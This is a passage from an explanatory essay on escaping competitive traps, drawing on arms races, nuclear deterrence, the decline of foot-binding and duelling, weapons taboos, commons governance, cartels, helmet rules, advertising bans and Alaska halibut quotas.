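In 1863 France and Britain had equal numbers of ironclads, but France was slightly ahead because its ships carried 146 guns to Britain's 116. By 1866 Britain had almost exactly three ironclads for every two French ones, which was the old ratio. The counts depend on which ships are included. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* gives Britain 11 ironclads in commission to France's 5 in 1864, and 34 to 16 by 1870. By either count, France had lost its lead within about five years of the first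 launch.

New technology had made Britain's existing ships obsolete but had not removed its ability to build more. Suppose that France builds two ironclads in the time Britain takes to build three, and starts *h* months earlier. After *t* months France has a number proportional to 2*t*, and Britain one proportional to 3(*t* − *h*). The two are equal when *t* = 3*h*. France launched its first ironclad in November 1859 and Britain in December 1860, thirteen months later, so the French lead should have lasted 39 months, until February 1863. Huntington's table shows four ships each at that date. So close a match is partly luck, but the reasoning holds. If the rival can build faster, a head start gives a lead that lasts a few times as long as the head start itself and then disappears.

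Britain lost the lead partly through its own conservatism. Its traditional rule was never to introduce anything that would make its existing ships obsolete, but to be ready with an emergency programme if another country did. The Admiralty kept laying down wooden ships until 1860, and in 1861 it asked for more money for timber than ever before. When it compared the British and French navies in 1858, one of its worries was that France had stockpiled more ship timber, which Breemer's *The Great Race* puts at 133,000 loads to Britain's 70,000. France gave up wooden ships first, even though it had plenty of timber and less coal and iron than Britain.

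Industrial capacity does not fully explain the naval race either. Lambert argues in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that it cannot be understood without the politics of Napoleon III's France and the divisions in the British cabinet, which could not be sure how the new ships would perform in battle. In 1905 Britain gave up its rule of waiting for others to innovate and began building HMS *Dreadnought*, whose design made the existing British fleet less valuable before a rival's design could.

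### Nuclear weapons and the war that did not happen

In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the atomic bomb had changed the purpose of armed forces from winning wars to preventing them, because no victory was worth losing one's own cities.

Nuclear deterrence required a second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive an attack and still retaliate. Without one, if a state could destroy all of its rival's bombers on the ground, it had a reason to strike first, and the rival had a reason to strike before that happened. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation made this point in 1959. In November 1960 the United States sent its first submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles on patrol. The submarine carried sixteen missiles, and the Soviet Union had no reliable way to find it.

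Even a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of such a force would leave fifty of a thousand warheads, enough to ruin any country. The payoff of attacking a rival who holds back (T in the notation used for the fish farmers) therefore falls far below the payoff of mutual restraint (R), and the choice between war and peace is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. It is also less of a security dilemma, since a government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

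The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but they kept arming. The American stockpile grew from about 3,700 warheads in 1956 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and the world total reached about 70,000 in 1986.

This is puzzling, because it seems a state could have enough second-strike weapons. Huntington noted that arms races would be impossible if every state armed to a fixed level without regard to the others, and that American policy in 1956 aimed at a "sufficiency" of air power. But the number of American weapons that would survive an attack depended on what the Soviet Union had, so the number needed kept changing. New weapons also raised doubts about whether existing ones would survive. The editors who reprinted Huntington's essay gave the example of missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States introduced them in 1970,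 the Soviet Union copied them, and American land-based missiles became more vulnerable.

The superpowers also carried their rivalry into other countries, where each armed the other's opponents, as in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Some strategists thought that safety from nuclear war made smaller wars more tempting. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

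Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and other scholars of nuclear accidents object that the long peace owed a good deal to luck. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Deterrence works on leaders who weigh the consequences, but a war could begin because somebody believed a false alarm. Defenders of deterrence reply that people checked the warning in each case because they knew how disastrous a mistake could be.

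The absence of a nuclear war does not settle the argument about deterrence. Both superpowers had the bomb by 1949. The chance of getting through the 77 years from then to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 93 per cent if the annual risk were 0.1 per cent, and 46 per cent if it were 1 per cent. A risk ten times lower makes the record only twice as likely, so anyone who began with a strong opinion about deterrence can reasonably keep it. Some scholars also give part of the credit to a nuclear taboo, a norm against using the weapons at all.

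A second-strike force also may not end the trap permanently, because it depends on weapons being hard to find. Better sensors and more accurate missiles could make mobile launchers or submarines easier to destroy, and a first strike might then look worthwhile again.

### When an invention ends a contest and when it restarts one

New technology can make food and lamp oil plentiful, but not naval superiority, because one side has it only if the other does not. This is the main reason industry could end the Malthusian trap while ironclads only started another arms race. Rivals for rank will use an invention to compete for it. Nuclear weapons are the partial exception, because they made fighting over rank ruinous, though governments kept spending money to compete for it.

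Abundance does not always end a competitive trap for good. After kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, nobody owned the whales, so hunting revived once people found a cheap way to catch them and a new use for the oil. The escape from the Malthusian trap has lasted longer because parents came to want fewer children. Even if an invention makes restraint cheap, a few producers may still profit from the old method, and then somebody has to forbid it. Governments banned ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, once manufacturers had substitutes.

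Nobody can schedule such an invention. High prices encourage people to look for one, as whale oil prices did in the 1850s, but they may find it late or find something else. In 1939 a Gulf Oil chemist took out patents that covered both natural and artificial sperm oil, but lubricant makers were still debating replacements 32 years later.

In 1983, President Reagan called on American scientists to invent a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", spent about $30 billion in ten years without producing a working missile shield. Even success might have started another race, because the editors who reprinted Huntington expected the Soviet Union to respond with weapons that could get through the shield. Competitors who count on a future invention to stop them will keep competing while they wait, and the invention that arrives may intensify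 the competition, as a better harpoon would among whalers.

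## Can a change of norms end one?

A change of norms can end a competitive trap, and the change lasts best when nobody would gain by returning to the old practice. Foot-binding and duelling survived for centuries, then disappeared and did not return. The norms against chemical and nuclear weapons are less secure, because a government might still gain by breaking them.

In a coordination game, a norm only has to move people from one convention to another. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, and since then no Swede has had a reason to switch back. In a prisoner's dilemma, cheating still pays after everyone has accepted the norm, so other people's disapproval has to work like a fine. If cheating gains someone *g*, the others notice it with probability *q*, and their disapproval costs the cheat *s*, restraint pays only while

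q × s > g.

On the fish farmers' lake, where *g* is $299 a month, disapproval has to be as bad for a cheat as losing almost $1,200 if the neighbours notice only one in four missing filters. Such a norm also lasts only if the neighbours keep shunning cheats, even when they lose a friend or a customer by doing so.

### Foot-binding as a marriage convention

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families folded their young daughters' toes under the foot and bandaged them tightly to stop the foot growing. Footbinding was extremely painful and could cause gangrene. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish the custom in 1665 with severe penalties, but failed. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, attributes its persistence to a bad convention in the marriage market. Parents believed that nobody would marry a daughter with natural feet, so even those who hated the custom followed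 it.

Mackie thought that female genital cutting in Africa persisted for the same reason, and cited a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. Of the women, 60 per cent wanted to abolish the practice, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their own daughters.

In 1874 missionaries in China founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that members' daughters would have men to marry. Chinese reformers adopted the method, and a society they founded in 1897 grew to 300,000 members.

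An example with invented numbers shows how such a pledge could work. Suppose a town has 101 families, and *m* is the number of other families that leave their daughters' feet natural. Natural feet are worth *m* − 20 to a family, because each family that accepts them adds a possible match. Binding is worth *m*/2, because bound feet stand out more as they become rarer.

| Other families with natural feet | Value of natural feet | Value of binding |
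|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 |

Everyone would be better off if all the families stopped footbinding, but a family deciding alone will bind its daughters' feet unless more than 40 others have already stopped. If 21 families pledge to stop together, each is no worse off than under the old custom, because 20 others stop too. Any of them could still gain 10 by breaking the pledge, so it helped that the pledges were public and that breaking one damaged a family's honour.

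The reformers also taught people about the harm binding did. If this lowers the value of binding by 12, the tipping point falls from 40 families to 16. The 21 pledged families are then enough to pass it, and the rest of the town stops binding without signing anything.

Mackie reports that in Ding county, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must describe successive groups of girls, because grown women kept their bound feet. Cartwright (2017) reports in *Foot-Binding* that a 1929 survey of more than 500 families in the county found that about half of all females had bound feet, including nearly all those over 40.

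### Did factory cloth end it instead?

The anthropologists Bossen and Gates (2017), in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, argue that foot-binding kept girls sitting still to do work their families needed. One woman from Shaanxi told them that her mother bound her feet when she was seven and sat her down to spin. She earned money or steamed bread for her yarn. On this account, mothers stopped binding when factory yarn and cloth became so cheap that handwork no longer paid. Jiao's review of the book notes that Bossen and Gates found this even in Ding county, which is better known for its experiments in mass education.

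The same mother also told her daughter that nobody would want her with big feet, so the story fits Mackie's explanation too.

Interviews with thousands of elderly women give the economic account some support. In Bossen and Gates's data, the odds of having bound feet were 2.1 times as high for girls who did handwork for income. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) used much of the same data but controlled for wealth, schooling and other differences. It found that girls who did such work were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet, and only 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. Hearing as a girl that the government prohibited binding made no difference to whether a woman had had bound feet.

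The first two figures are closer than they look. If 57 per cent of girls without paid handwork had bound feet, multiplying the odds by 2.1 would raise the share to about 74 per cent, which is 1.3 times as high. The Sichuan results are harder to reconcile. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also found that girls with bound feet spun no more cotton a day than other girls, which counts against the idea that binding made them better workers.

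Other evidence casts doubt on the marriage account. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown, Bossen and colleagues, 2012) reports that 99 per cent of the 7,314 women surveyed married, although only 66 per cent of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Outside Sichuan, bound feet generally did not help a woman marry into a richer household. But parents could have wrongly believed that binding improved a daughter's marriage prospects, especially if testing that belief meant risking her future. Many families had already stopped binding by the time these women married, so their experience is weak evidence of what the first family to stop would have faced.

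Taiwan offers evidence for both sides. The share of adult women there with bound feet fell from 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920, while sugar cane was creating field work for women. Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021), in *Sweet Unbinding*, found that more women removed their bindings in townships where cane spread faster. They used the routes of private railways that carried only cane to check that cane was the cause. They also found that Hoklo families, who traditionally bound their daughters' feet, did so less where they had more Hakka neighbours. This supports the marriage account, because the Hakka did not bind feet or look for brides with bound feet.

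Rose Hadshar (2022), in *How moral progress happens*, concludes that the campaign probably ended foot-binding years or even decades earlier in the cities, but that economic change would have ended it anyway. This seems fair. The first societies came before large imports of yarn, and by 1911 machines still spun only about a quarter of China's yarn. Most village women could not read, and there is little sign that the campaign reached them directly.

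The loss of handwork alone probably cannot explain so complete a collapse. If handwork made binding 1.24 times as likely, losing it would reduce a rate of 99 per cent only to about 80 per cent. But that figure compares girls in the same county, so it would miss any effect that cheap cloth had on a whole county at once. The marriage convention could also have magnified a modest economic change. In the invented town, cheap cloth could lower the value of binding by 12, as a pamphlet could. Mackie, who saw some of Gates's early results, thought the two explanations were complementary.

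### How large a minority does it take?

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first acts alone, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins in. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would act and nobody would follow. The two groups' opinions are almost identical and would be hard to distinguish in a survey, which is one reason people seldom foresee the end of a bad custom.

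In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could start such a change. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, they recruited ten groups of 20 people and paid them to agree on a linguistic norm, the name of a person in a picture. Once a group had settled on one, the researchers added confederates who always used a different name. Minorities of less than about 25 per cent failed, while those that reached that size won over most of the group, and in one trial a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

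The threshold can differ from a quarter. The participants in the experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another, while parents in China believed that their daughters' futures were at stake. In the invented town, the threshold was about 40 per cent before the reformers' lessons and about 16 per cent afterwards.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) describes experiments in which people gradually came to prefer a new norm but were penalized for acting differently from others in their group. Many groups kept the harmful old norm even after most members would have gained from a change. Helping people see that the others would benefit too made a change much more likely.

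### Why gentlemen stopped duelling

A gentleman who refused a duel could lose his friends and his career, so men who thought duelling was wrong still fought. Before the duel that killed him in 1804, the American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote that he opposed duelling, but that refusing would probably end his usefulness in public life.

The law alone did little to stop dueling. In England, killing a man in a duel was murder, but juries rarely convicted. In 1841 the House of Lords acquitted Lord Cardigan, who had wounded a former officer in a duel, because the prosecution had not properly proved the victim's full name.

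Ridicule helped to weaken duelling. Cartoonists mocked the Duke of Wellington for fighting a duel in 1829 while he was prime minister. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that duelling also lost its appeal as men lower down the social scale took it up, because it no longer marked out a gentleman. But ridicule was not enough in France. Mark Twain joked that the main danger of a French duel was catching cold in the open air, yet duels remained common there until the First World War.

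British army officers once risked their positions by refusing to duel. In 1843 an officer killed his brother-in-law in a duel in London, and the government refused the widow a pension. The next year the army made duelling grounds for dismissal and declared it honourable to apologise or to accept an apology. The last known fatal duel between Englishmen in England took place in 1845. German criminal law also banned duels, but an army officer who refused one could lose his commission, and duelling lasted there into the twentieth century.

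The army's rule worked quickly because much of the British elite had already turned against duelling, so it is hard to say how much the rule or the shift in opinion would have achieved alone. The custom ended once a gentleman could refuse a challenge without disgrace, because nothing else sustained it. Quarrels over reputation continued, but some moved to the libel courts, where the loser risked money rather than his life.

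### The taboo on chemical weapons

In 1899 many governments agreed not to use shells designed solely to spread poison gas. Germany got around the wording in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, but states could still stockpile them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe kept large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield.

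Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that the military limitations of chemical weapons cannot fully explain this restraint. People had also condemned submarines and bombers, yet these became normal weapons while gas did not. Price thinks it mattered that governments had singled gas out as illegitimate before anyone had used it on a large scale.

Sceptics reply that gas was unreliable, because it depended on the wind and trained soldiers had masks, and that its users feared retaliation. The record of breaches supports them, because most of the victims could not easily retaliate with chemical weapons. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1988 it killed up to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons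 in the Iran-Iraq war but imposed no sanctions.

Sceptics have a harder time explaining why President Roosevelt would not use gas first against Japanese garrisons on Pacific islands. American planners considered it, and the garrisons had little means of retaliating.

The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, near Damascus in August 2013. The American estimate was 1,429 dead, though other counts were much lower. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of its declared stockpile. But the Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, later counted 336 chemical attacks in the war, about 90 per cent of them after August 2013. Most involved chlorine, which has so many civilian uses that no government could be made to give it up.

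Iraq and Syria both denied or disputed their chemical attacks, which suggests they expected some penalty for admitting them. But denial is easy, and the prospect of disapproval did not prevent the attack on Halabja.

### The taboo on nuclear weapons

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it less easily explains why nuclear states have accepted stalemate or defeat against countries without the bomb. The United States did so in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did so in Afghanistan.

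Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to see first use of nuclear weapons as illegitimate, partly against their own wishes. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false, and he wanted to break it down. By the 1991 war with Iraq, nuclear use was hardly a serious option.

The objection about usefulness applies here too. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam, which had few suitable targets, and that the United States had more to lose if its enemies obtained nuclear weapons and retaliated. Leaders also worried that using the bomb once would encourage other states to build or use their own. This worry gave them a self-interested reason for restraint but also a reason to preserve the norm, so it is difficult to separate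 the effect of self-interest from that of the norm.

### Visible breaches and small gains

A survey experiment suggests that the nuclear taboo could weaken quickly if nuclear weapons were more useful. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. When both were equally likely to succeed, about one in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Presidents may be more cautious than survey respondents, but the result matches what the inequality at the start of this section predicts as *g* rises.

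The nuclear taboo has the advantage that nobody can hide a nuclear attack. A chlorine attack is much easier to deny, and investigators may need months to establish who carried it out. Even a visible breach goes unpunished if other governments have reasons to ignore it, as many did when Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran.

Norms are easiest to follow when people have little to gain by cheating. The biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 gave up only months of work, and their field was small enough for colleagues to notice a breach. The slave trade was so profitable that moral condemnation did not stop it, and Britain used its navy to suppress it. Where cheating is profitable and easy to hide, a norm is likely to need inspectors and someone willing to punish cheats.

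## Can competitors restrain themselves, or do they need a government?

Competitors can restrain themselves without a government, and a few groups have done so for centuries. They succeed mostly where they know each other, can see what the others are doing and can keep newcomers out. Otherwise they usually need someone with the power to make rules, but competitors can also use that power to benefit themselves in ways that harm everyone else.

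### Villages that police their own commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied farmers and herders who shared water, pasture or forest and managed it themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described groups in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines whose arrangements had lasted from 100 to more than 1,000 years. Their rules differed widely, but all the groups met seven general conditions, and the larger ones met an eighth.

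| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | From 1483, outsiders who bought land in the Swiss village of Törbel gained no right to its common pasture |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Farmers near Valencia take the water they need in turn, but in drier Murcia each has a fixed time |
| Users can help to change the rules | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes |
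| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Valencia's farmers elect the official who oversees the canal guards |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Japanese villages punished offenders with anything from a demand for sake to banishment |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral, without lawyers |
| A government that lets users organise | Irrigators in eastern Spain had secured their autonomy before a centralised monarchy came to dominate the country |
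| Layers of organisation in large systems | Nine Philippine irrigation societies jointly rebuild one dam |

A surviving book of fines from Castellón, near Valencia, shows how well such a system could work. Guards and farmers brought 441 successful charges in 1443. The town had about 1,000 irrigators, and each had roughly 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or about 25,000 in all. The book records about 200 thefts, or 0.8 per cent of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts in four, farmers passed up about 97 per cent of their chances to steal water.

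Most fines were no more than a few pennies, and stolen water could save a season's crop, so fear of being fined cannot explain why farmers obeyed the rules. Ostrom argues that most farmers would obey as long as they could see others obeying. Guards imposed more than one fine a day, so everyone regularly heard that somebody was watching. Watching also took little effort. In Valencia, the next farmer in line waits near the canal and has good reason to notice if a neighbour wastes water or takes it out of turn.

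These communities were more forgiving than the imaginary fish farmers, whose rule was to stop filtering permanently after one defection. Ostrom found no real community that punished cheating that way. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody broke the wood-cutting rules and almost everybody knew it, but the commons did not collapse.

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they make self-government look easier than it is. But Ostrom also studied failures, and the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* notes that they usually lacked such institutions. The successful villages also had advantages that few industries share. Families expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, so they valued next year's harvest almost as much as this year's. No group was sharply divided by wealth or ethnicity.

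### Truces between enemy trenches

Restraint can develop even between people who have orders to kill each other. On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, opposing units often avoided doing each other much harm. They held their fire at mealtimes. Some gunners shelled the same spot at the same hour every day, so the other side knew when to stay away. Snipers sometimes fired at one point on a cottage wall until they made a hole in it, to show what they could do if the truce ended. The political scientist Robert Axelrod described these truces in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), using soldiers' letters, diaries and memoirs that the sociologist Tony Ashworth had gathered.

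Axelrod treated this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter each side gained by weakening the other, but the same units faced each other for weeks and could always shoot back. Many units answered each attack with two or three of their own. The soldiers didn't have to like each other or negotiate, and units leaving the line could explain the arrangement to their replacements.

Their commanders wanted to wear the enemy down, so they saw the truces as a failure of discipline. They forbade fraternisation, but they could not easily tell whether a gunner had missed on purpose. Raids on enemy trenches, by parties of 10 to 200 men, solved this problem. Each raid left evidence in the form of prisoners or casualties, so no unit could pretend to have made one. Raids also provoked revenge, and the truces broke down. The truces had depended on soldiers being able to verify each other's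 restraint while hiding it from their superiors, and raids let the superiors check.

### The pause on gene-splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into detailed rules in 1976.

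Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories could do the work, and several of the people best placed to go ahead had signed the letter. The NIH paid for much of the American research, so a laboratory that ignored the request might have put its grants at risk. The scientists also knew they would meet within months to reconsider, and they could carry on with most of their other work.

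Commercial and scientific rewards soon made restraint harder. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, and used a carrier for the DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Private companies had to follow the NIH rules only if they took NIH money, although many said they would follow them anyway.

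### How long do cartels last?

Companies that secretly fix prices are also escaping a trap. Each would gain by charging a little less than the others, but if they all did, most of the profit would disappear. Such cartels are illegal in many countries, so their members cannot ask a court to enforce the agreement.

Suppose that *n* equal companies share a monopoly profit of 1 in each period. A company that keeps to the agreement earns 1/*n* every time. One that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. With δ as the weight on the next period's profit, keeping to the agreement pays if

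1 / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two companies need a δ of at least 0.5, and ten need at least 0.9. This is one reason cartels form more easily in industries with few companies.

Cartels last about five years on average, according to *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of many earlier studies. Many collapse within a year, while others last for decades. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer refused to cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

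Researchers know mainly about cartels that prosecutors caught or that operated legally and left records, so the true average lifespan could be quite different. Some samples give longer averages. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* puts the average at eight years for a set of cartels from the 1990s.

In 19 industries that researchers had examined closely, new competitors were the main cause of just over a third of cartel breakdowns, and bargaining problems caused about a quarter. Cheating, which economists have usually expected to destroy cartels, caused fewer than one in ten. In larger samples, which often don't separate cheating from disagreement, the two together account for between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns.

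Successful cartels worked to make cheating easy to see and correct. The makers of citric acid, who fixed prices from 1991 to 1995, shared their monthly sales figures. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from one that had fallen short of its quota. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may have caused some of these breakups, but cartels already in trouble would also have had more cheating to punish.

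Newcomers are a harder problem, because the high price that members get by restraining themselves also attracts outsiders. Castellón's irrigators could refuse water to outsiders, but most companies have no right to keep new competitors out of their industry.

When a cartel succeeds, its customers pay higher prices. Graphite electrode prices in the United States rose by more than 50 per cent while a cartel operated between 1992 and 1997, although some of the increase may have had other causes. Competition law therefore forbids most such agreements, and it could also hinder a pact among AI companies.

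### Why hockey players wanted a helmet rule

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a hockey stick. Most professionals kept playing without helmets. Some told *Newsweek* that helmets would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did. He added that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one.

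*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) uses hockey players' decisions about wearing helmets to introduce a general theory of choices whose results depend on what others choose. If playing without a helmet gives a player a slight edge, the edge disappears when everyone does it, but the danger remains. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players nearly always supported a helmet rule when they voted in secret.

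A rule can also change what an action means. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks this of a baseball batter, who has to wear one. Schelling also describes boys who would never have chosen to hire a dinner jacket for a school dance but liked being forced to wear one. In such cases a rule both punishes defection and makes restraint easier.

Schelling then asks how many people must hold back for them to benefit from doing so, even if nobody else joins in. On the fish farmers' lake, it takes 301 owners. If 301 filter and 699 do not, each owner who filters earns $1 a month, compared with nothing when everyone pollutes. Each owner who doesn't filter earns $301 a month, so the pact would be viable but would probably cause resentment. In other contests, the number of outsiders matters more than the number of members. Schelling points out that if enough ships hunt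 whales freely, no group of whalers, however large, can gain by holding back.

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for players who signed their first professional contract after 1 June that year. Veterans could sign a waiver and go without. The last player to do so, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. Most players already wore helmets in 1979, so the rule completed a change that fear of injury had begun. The league was a private body, but it was able to enforce the rule because it decided who could play.

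### Did the cigarette advertising ban help the cigarette companies?

American cigarette companies spent $361 million on advertising and promotion in 1970, according to the Federal Trade Commission. If the advertisements mainly persuaded smokers to switch brands, much of this spending cancelled out, but a company that stopped alone would have lost customers. In 1969 the companies offered to agree to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress would exempt the agreement from antitrust law. Congress instead banned broadcast cigarette advertisements from 2 January 1971.

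Spending fell to $252 million that year, but *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011) points out that it passed its earlier level within five years. It reached $491 million in 1975, close to the 1970 figure after inflation, and continued to rise. The companies kept competing despite the ban by moving money into print and later into promotions, such as discounts and free gifts.

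The companies may still have gained, because print ads were less effective at taking customers from established brands. Gallet's *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had stimulated competition between cigarette makers before the ban. Eckard's *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) found higher profit margins and other signs of weaker competition afterwards. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to stay with the same brand, but also more sensitive to price, which should have made it harder to raise prices.

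Smoking did not fall immediately after the ban. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that consumption per adult fell from about 4,280 cigarettes in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970, then rose to 4,148 in 1973. One likely reason is that most anti-smoking messages left the air along with the advertisements. Since 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had also been required to carry those messages. A 1979 article, republished online by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the ban as a neat example of an industry using regulation for its own purposes.

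The ban's own effect on smoking is harder to determine. Gallet found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after 1971. This supports the argument, described in *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (2007), that bans cannot reduce consumption. But Saffer and Chaloupka, in *The Effect of Tobacco Advertising Bans on Tobacco Consumption* (2000), compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive bans reduced smoking, while limited ones had little or no effect. The American ban was limited and left companies plenty of other places to advertise.

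Competition between cigarette companies sometimes helped the public. Smaller companies ran blunt advertisements about health to win customers from larger ones, and these advertisements damaged the whole industry. According to another Cato Institute article, FTC regulation ended both the advertisements and the improvements in cigarette design that competition had encouraged.

### How quotas ended a race for halibut

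Off Alaska, regulators limited the total catch of halibut and closed the season when the fleet reached the limit. This restrained the total catch but gave every crew a reason to fish faster than the others. Owners bought more equipment, and regulators responded with shorter seasons. By the early 1990s, the fleet was landing its whole limit, about 43 million pounds, in a few days a year, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*. A report by Alaska's fisheries licensing agency, the CFEC, notes that small boats were in particular danger when one of these openings fell in bad weather.

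A simple model shows how wasteful this can be. Suppose *n* identical boats race for a catch worth *V*, and each boat's share of the fish equals its share of what the fleet spends on speed. A boat that spends *x* while the others spend a total of *X* earns

Vx / (x + X) − x.

Another dollar on speed stops paying when VX / (x + X)² = 1. If every boat spends the same, *X* is (n − 1)x, and the fleet's total spending comes to

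V(n − 1) / n.

Two boats would spend half the value of the catch on racing, and a hundred would spend 99 per cent. Real crews differ in skill and luck, so they probably waste less.

In 1995 the US government gave each eligible owner an individual quota, a fixed percentage of each year's total catch. Crews could then fish whenever they liked during a season of about eight months. Going out in a storm no longer got a crew more fish, because it could catch the same quota later. The number of boats fell by more than a third in the first year, as some owners sold their quotas and left.

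The hardest question was who should own the quotas. The regional fishery council spent fourteen years considering ways to limit entry, which its officials Pautzke and Oliver (1997) take as a sign of how controversial the programme was. The government gave the quotas away, mainly to people who had owned or leased boats in the late 1980s, in proportion to their past catches. Crew members received nothing for their work on those boats, and newcomers had to buy quota. In November 1995 about 57 per cent of quota holders together held less than 11 per cent of the quota, according to *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*. Much of this inequality reflected earlier differences in catches, which the quotas turned into differences in what people owned.

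The council tried to protect small operators. DiCosimo's *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* describes the plan's low caps on how much quota could be concentrated and its limits on transfers between boats of different sizes. The rule that created the quotas, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Pacific Halibut Fisheries; Groundfish of the Gulf of Alaska*, also set up a programme for communities in western Alaska.

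Quotas have slowed the race to fish elsewhere too. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (2017), compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that had not, before and after the change. They found strong evidence that catch shares lengthened the fishing season.

The evidence that quotas protect fish is less direct. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined catches in more than 11,000 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, and counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, about 14 per cent of the fisheries with individual quotas had collapsed, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Governments may have introduced quotas first in fisheries that were easier to manage. The paper tried to allow for such differences, but only 121 of the fisheries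 had quotas. Catches can also fall because regulators cut the limit or buyers lose interest, rather than because the fish have gone.

### Where the law falls short

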